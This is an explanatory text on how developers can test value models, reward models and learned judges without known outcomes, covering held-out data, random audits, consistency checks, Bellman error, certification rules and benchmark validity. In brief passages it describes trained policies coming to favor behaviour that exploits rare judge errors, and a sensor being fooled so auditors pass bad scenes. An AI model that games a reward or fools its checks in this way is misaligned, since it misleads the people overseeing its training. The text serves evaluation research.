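A pessimistic system needs an accurate measure of how uncertain its estimates are, and MCVL needs a simulation that gives bad policies low scores. Developers can't check either directly when the true outcomes are missing. They can test a value model indirectly, but every such test misses some kinds of error.

### Hiding outcomes that are already known

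The most direct test uses cases whose outcomes are known. The developer hides the outcomes from the model, records its predictions and compares them with the outcomes. This measures the model's error on the test cases, but the developer wants to know its error on cases whose outcomes can't be checked. The test cases therefore have to differ from the training cases in the same way that the uncheckable cases will.

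Suppose a hospital has records up to 2025 and plans to use a value model in 2027. If it holds out a random tenth of the records for testing, the test patients come from the same years and had the same doctors as the training patients. This test can show that the model has memorised individual patients, but not that it goes out of date. Training on records up to 2023 and testing on those from 2025 would reproduce the two-year gap.

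| How the real cases will differ | What to hide during training |
|---|---|
| They come later | Everything after a cut-off date |
| They involve a new action | Every case that received one particular action |
| They are harder | Every case above a certain difficulty |

The choice of test cases can matter a lot. ForeCritic, the model that compares machine-learning programs, was less accurate when neither program had appeared in training. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to judge robots' behaviour, describes a similar gap in one learned judge, whose accuracy differed by eight percentage points between real video and video of the same tasks generated by a world model.

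Hiding one action tests the model only on cases where that action was taken and its outcome was recorded. If doctors gave the hidden treatment mostly to mild cases, the test mostly measures how well the model predicts for mild cases. It also misses any error confined to kinds of cases whose outcomes were never recorded.

The main drawback of hiding records for testing is that the model can't train on them, and the records that make the most informative test are often also the most useful for training. If a hospital hides its latest two years of records, the model it tests will have learned from older data than the model it could deploy.

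A developer can also use hidden outcomes to set a margin of error for later predictions. In *conformal prediction*, the developer sorts the errors on the hidden cases by size and uses one of the larger ones as the margin. With 99 hidden cases, the 95th smallest error gives a 95% margin. If the next case comes from the same pool, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th, so it has a 95% chance of falling within the margin.

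This guarantee no longer holds when a system selects cases by their scores, because the selected cases don't come from the same pool. Suppose a system predicts the value of 1,000 new actions, and about 50 of the predictions are wrong by more than the margin. If it takes the 20 actions with the highest predictions, all 20 could be among those 50.

### Random audits

A developer can also pick a random sample of the cases the model handles in use and have someone check them carefully. If the model fails on a share p of cases, n random checks all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on p:

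p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 checks without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.99%. If the true rate were higher, all 300 checks would pass less than 5% of the time. The bound is close to 3/n, where n is the number of checks, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks without a failure.

The developer has to set the number of checks in advance and report every audit. If the true failure rate is 1%, a single audit of 300 cases has a 4.9% chance of finding no failures. A developer who runs 20 of these audits has a 63% chance that at least one will find no failures, and could publish only that one.

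The bound applies only to the population the developer sampled. The reward model described earlier gives its highest score to one terrible answer in 1,000. An audit of 300 random answers has a 74% chance of containing no terrible ones, but a system that takes the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers will usually pick one. The developer should therefore audit the answers the system chooses, and repeat the audit whenever training changes the policy.

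The auditor must also be able to recognise failures. If they recognise only half, 300 clean checks imply a bound of 2% on the failure rate, and if they recognise one in ten, the bound is 10%. If they can't recognise any, no number of checks gives a bound. In the SmartVault example, auditors who watched only the footage would pass every scene in which a sensor had been fooled.

Some audits can create outcomes that would otherwise be missing. A bank could approve a small random sample of the applicants its model rejects and see how many repay. Some of them would default, but the bank would be testing the model on cases that ordinary records leave out.

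### Contradictions between predictions

A developer can sometimes detect errors without knowing the true outcome, because a model's predictions may contradict each other. Suppose a model gives a patient a 70% chance of being alive in five years and an 80% chance of being alive in ten. Anyone alive in ten years must also be alive in five, so the true ten-year chance can't be higher than the five-year one. At least one of the forecasts must be off by 5 points or more, though the developer can't tell which from the contradiction alone.

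If the model predicts 70% and 60% instead, the forecasts don't contradict each other. But the true chances could be 40% and 20%, in which case both forecasts would be badly wrong and the check would not detect the errors.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this idea to tasks where the right answer is hard to verify. They began with Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays better than any human. It rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The researchers looked for pairs of positions that should have the same rating:

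| Check | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning or reflecting a board without pawns | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the engine's own recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two players' positions | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but some were serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a move that allowed White to force checkmate. After the move, its estimate fell to 0%.

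These checks work without known outcomes because they require only extra runs of the model and a rule that people can verify. However, random sampling finds rare contradictions slowly. A search algorithm that gradually altered positions to make the ratings disagree more found up to nine times as many large contradictions. Giving Leela eight times as much search per position reduced the number of contradictions by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

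They also tested forecasts by two of OpenAI's language models. Each figure in the table is the share of tests with a violation above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For an event and its opposite, a violation above 0.2 means the two probabilities add up to less than 80% or more than 120%.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
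| Totals and records move only one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Randomness in the models' answers explained less than a fifth of the large violations in the rewording test. GPT-4 did much better on the first three rules but only slightly better on the last, so harder checks may still reveal errors in better models.

Consistency checks also apply to bail decisions, where the court never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects, along with altered versions of each record. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail but would have granted it if the suspect's record had been *worse*. In each case, at least one of the two decisions must be wrong, whatever the right bail policy is.

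### Do consistent forecasters forecast better?

A consistency check would be more useful if the number of violations indicated how accurate a forecaster is. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) compared violations with accuracy, using questions that had since resolved. They tested eight language models, some with several prompting methods, on ten kinds of check.

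They measured a contradiction by how much money someone could make from it. If a forecaster gives each of two candidates a 60% chance and one of them must win, a bettor can sell it two tickets for 60 cents each, where the winner's ticket pays a dollar. The bettor collects $1.20, pays out $1 and keeps 20 cents, whoever wins. In the paper's version, prices change as the bettor trades. If the forecaster gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, the guaranteed profit is

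−2 log[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

The measure is about 0.010 for 50% and 60%, and about 0.057 for 89% and 1%. Each pair adds up to ten points more or less than 100%, but the second scores worse because it includes a probability close to zero. The researchers counted any value of 0.01 or more as a violation.

The table shows how often o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, violated some of these rules. It also shows the correlation between violation size and Brier score across all the forecasters. A higher Brier score means less accurate forecasts, so a useful check should have a correlation well above zero.

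| Rule | Violations, forecasting-site questions | Correlation | Violations, news questions | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 58% | 0.60 | 52% | −0.36 |
| Rewording doesn't change the answer | 56% | 0.57 | 53% | 0.13 |
| If A implies B, B is at least as likely | 27% | 0.51 | 18% | 0.21 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 | 66% | 0.71 |
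| All ten rules combined | – | 0.62 | – | 0.49 |

The fourth rule predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions. Its correlation of 0.92 is the highest of ten, so it is probably somewhat too high, as the highest of several estimates usually is. The first rule was useful on one set and misleading on the other.

Some of the correlation arises because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38 on the same two sets of questions, not far below the correlations for the combined rules. The researchers caution that they tested only a limited range of forecasters.

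A forecaster can pass checks without any skill. Answering 50% to every question satisfies the rules about opposites and rewording, and a third rule that compares a forecast with the average of two conditional forecasts.

Consistency also becomes a much weaker test when a developer optimises for it. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that answers related questions and adjusts its answers to remove contradictions. This made it more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve its consistency on other rules or its accuracy. Fluri and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2023. Prompting GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite cut large violations of the rule linking those two answers from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations of the rule that rewording a question should not change the answer rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

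Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028. Developers can run these checks now and, once the questions resolve, see whether the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate over several years.

### Why a small Bellman error proves little

The Bellman equation, the identity behind bootstrapping, is a consistency rule too. The *Bellman error* is the difference between its two sides:

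δ(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) − E[r + γQ̂(s′, a′)]

The Bellman error is an appealing measure of accuracy because developers can estimate it from recorded steps without waiting for a final outcome. If it is zero for every situation and action, the learned value model Q̂ is the true value function.

A small Bellman error is nonetheless weak evidence of accurate values, as Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) show in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*. One reason is that mistakes on the two sides can cancel. If the model's value is too high by e now and by e′ at the next step, and the next step is certain, the Bellman error is e − γe′. With γ = 0.99, two models could look like this:

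| Model's values | Typical value error | Typical Bellman error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 too high everywhere | 50 | 0.5 |
| Alternately 1 too high and 1 too low | 1 | 1.99 |

A developer who chose the model with the smaller Bellman error would get values that are 50 times less accurate. (The first model would still rank actions correctly, since it overrates all of them equally. But it would be useless for deciding whether any action is worth its cost.)

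The other reason is that records are limited. Suppose every recorded driver walked five minutes from the office to the car park and then took the highway, and we want to know how long the trip takes by the back road. From the records, we can conclude only that the back-road trip takes five minutes longer from the office than from the car park. Estimates of 25 and 20 minutes fit this exactly, and so do 205 and 200. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that with finite data, infinitely many wrong value functions can have a Bellman error of zero.

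The test is therefore easy to run, but it misses errors that nearby estimates share and errors about actions that the records don't contain, both of which bootstrapping can produce.

### Accepting a change only if it helps in every possible world

To decide whether to replace a policy, a developer doesn't need an exact value for either the old or the new one, only good evidence that the new one is better. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, a preprint from September, propose a rule for this. The developer considers every world model that the evidence has not ruled out, scores both policies in each, and accepts the new policy only if it wins in all of them. If C is the set of worlds still considered possible and J_N(π) is the return of policy π in world N, the condition is

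min over N in C of [J_N(new) − J_N(current)] > 0

Suppose a hospital's evidence leaves three possibilities:

| Possible world | Survival, current policy | Survival, new policy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 76% | +6 |
| B | 68% | 70% | +2 |
| C | 72% | 71% | −1 |

The average gain is 2.3 points, but the rule rejects the new policy because it loses in world C. If further tests rule out C, the rule accepts it with a guaranteed gain of at least 2 points. A rejection therefore doesn't mean that the new policy is worse. (Sensitivity analysis for hidden confounding works in a similar way, with the assumed limit Γ determining which worlds remain possible.)

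Checking every possible world is usually impractical, so Zhu and colleagues derive a stricter condition that is easier to compute. The predicted gain must exceed the combined allowances for errors in the world model and sampling noise. The proof uses the same arithmetic as the commuting example, where the bootstrapping errors along the drive added up to the error in the original forecast.

Suppose the world model's rewards are right but its probabilities for what happens next can be off by up to ε. For a plan of H steps with rewards between 0 and R, the allowance for model error is

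R H(H − 1) ε

If ε is 1% and the maximum reward is 1 per step, a 10-step plan needs a predicted gain of more than 0.9, out of a possible return of 10. A 20-step plan needs more than 3.8, out of a possible 20.

The paper also proves that arbitrarily small errors in a world model can reverse the ranking of two actions. Suppose one action succeeds 50% of the time and another 49.9%, but the model predicts 50% and 50.1%. The model is off by only 0.2 percentage points on the second action, yet it ranks the worse action first. No level of accuracy is enough by itself to justify a choice, because the error has to be small compared with the gap between the options. Tiny errors don't always do much harm, though, and in this example choosing the worse action lowers the chance of success by only 0.1 percentage points.

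A very inaccurate model can still be good enough to evaluate policies. For example, if a model always predicts the wrong colour for a hospital's walls but correctly predicts everything that affects survival, its value estimates for every policy are exact.

Certification can require a lot of data. For example, a task might have 16 situations, four actions, four steps and a reward of at most 1 per step. By the paper's formula, about 3,900 fresh trials of each action in each situation, or 250,000 in total, are enough to certify a gain of 1.2 with 95% confidence, if the world model is exactly right. Certifying a gain of 0.12 would take 100 times as many trials. The developer can reuse the trials to assess any number of later policies for the same task.

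In simulated worlds with 16 situations, the rule reduced harmful uses of the world model from 5.10% to 0.30% of 11,520 requests. The researchers then applied a calibrated version to a language model choosing software tools. On its own, the model succeeded on 63.5% of tasks. It succeeded on 50.8% when it accepted every change suggested with the help of a world model, and on 91.6% when it used the calibrated rule. These results support the rule as a filter, but they don't test the formal guarantee.

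The guarantee fails if the true world is outside the set. The reusable version also assumes that the rewards are known and that the developer can try every action in every situation. A hospital can't experiment that freely, and the rewards aren't known when nobody can judge the outcome.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that failures in use may not show what needs fixing. Suppose a route planner considers only the highway and the back road, and its world model predicts that both will be too slow. It takes the highway every day and arrives late. The world model may be wrong about the back road, which would have been fast enough, or the planner's search may be too narrow, because only a third road would have been fast enough. More drives on the highway can't distinguish these explanations, but trying the back road can.

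### Who checks the judges of robots?

A developer often has to rely on some judgment of the results, and that judgment also needs testing. Wan and colleagues' survey covers four sources of judgment about robots: people, fixed rules, trained models, and signals from inside the robot's own software, such as its uncertainty about its next move. People understand the task best but are slow and expensive. The robot's own signals take almost no resources to collect but mostly measure whether its behaviour is familiar, so a familiar-looking failure can get a high score. In general, Wan and colleagues find that the less time and fewer resources a judgment takes, the less it proves about the task.

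Researchers usually test a learned judge by measuring how often it agrees with people on a fixed set of recordings. Test sets range from about a hundred video clips to a few thousand recordings, and papers tend to report the agreement rate without a margin of error. At 80% agreement, the 95% margin is about 8 points either way with 100 clips and 1.4 points with 3,000. Papers also rarely report how often the people were wrong. If people mislabel 5% of the recordings, a perfect judge will agree with them only 95% of the time.

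How accurate a judge must be depends on its use. For choosing training data or ranking finished policies, a low average error may be enough. For rewarding a policy during training, or deciding whether a robot may carry out an action, a rare error can be disastrous because the system may come to favor behavior that triggers it. Wan and colleagues found that every accuracy figure they collected came from recordings that nobody had selected to fool the judge.

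They recommend nine measurements. Six are for judges that only select among existing cases:

- the number of independent trials
- false positives and false negatives, counted separately
- where the recordings came from
- agreement with people, and between people
- calibration
- the change in error on a new type of robot

The other three are for judges that a policy is trained to satisfy. Developers should measure the judge's error at the start and end of training, search deliberately for failures that it accepts, and ask a panel of other judges how much of the apparent improvement is real. The last of these is the ratio

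panel's gain / training judge's gain

If the training judge's average score rises by 0.30 and the panel's by 0.06, a fifth of the improvement shows up in the panel's scores. The panel takes little work to set up if suitable judges already exist, but it misses any error that its members share with the training judge.

### Do benchmark scores predict the results of training?

Developers often choose a reward model by its benchmark score, usually the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. They want this score to predict how good a policy will be after training on the reward model.

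A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark may not reliably predict how good a policy it will produce. A benchmark uses a fixed set of answers, while training keeps changing the answers that the reward model has to score. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the policy gradually moves away from the reward model's training data, so the reward model has to extrapolate. A reward model that ranks 95% of pairs correctly but always overrates confident answers could therefore produce a worse policy than one that ranks 85% correctly and makes scattered mistakes.

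Experiments on language models support this concern. Wan and colleagues cite work in which a weak judge's scores rose during training but an independent panel did not confirm the gains, and the gap between the two widened as training continued. They say no one has yet run the corresponding measurement for robots, where researchers rarely report both a judge's agreement rate and the quality of the policy trained with it.

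How a developer uses the scores also matters. The evaluators that Sun and colleagues trained on easy mathematics improved voting among finished solutions to harder problems but hurt performance when used for direct preference optimization, so one benchmark score can't predict both effects.

Low accuracy doesn't rule out good training results either. The critic that Wang and colleagues built was barely better than chance at telling good steps from bad ones, yet the same kind of critic helped train a better policy. Pan and colleagues point out that the result of training also depends on the algorithm, the data and how the policy samples its answers, so it is hard to attribute an improvement to the reward model. The same difficulty applies to the critic, although it is a value function rather than a reward model.

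A fair test would train one policy with each reward model and keep everything else the same. This is expensive, and a few training runs are weak evidence. With five reward models, chance alone produces a rank correlation of 0.8 or higher between benchmark scores and training results one time in 15. A developer who can afford only one run can have people label some of the policy's answers from the start and end of training, then check whether the reward model's error has grown.
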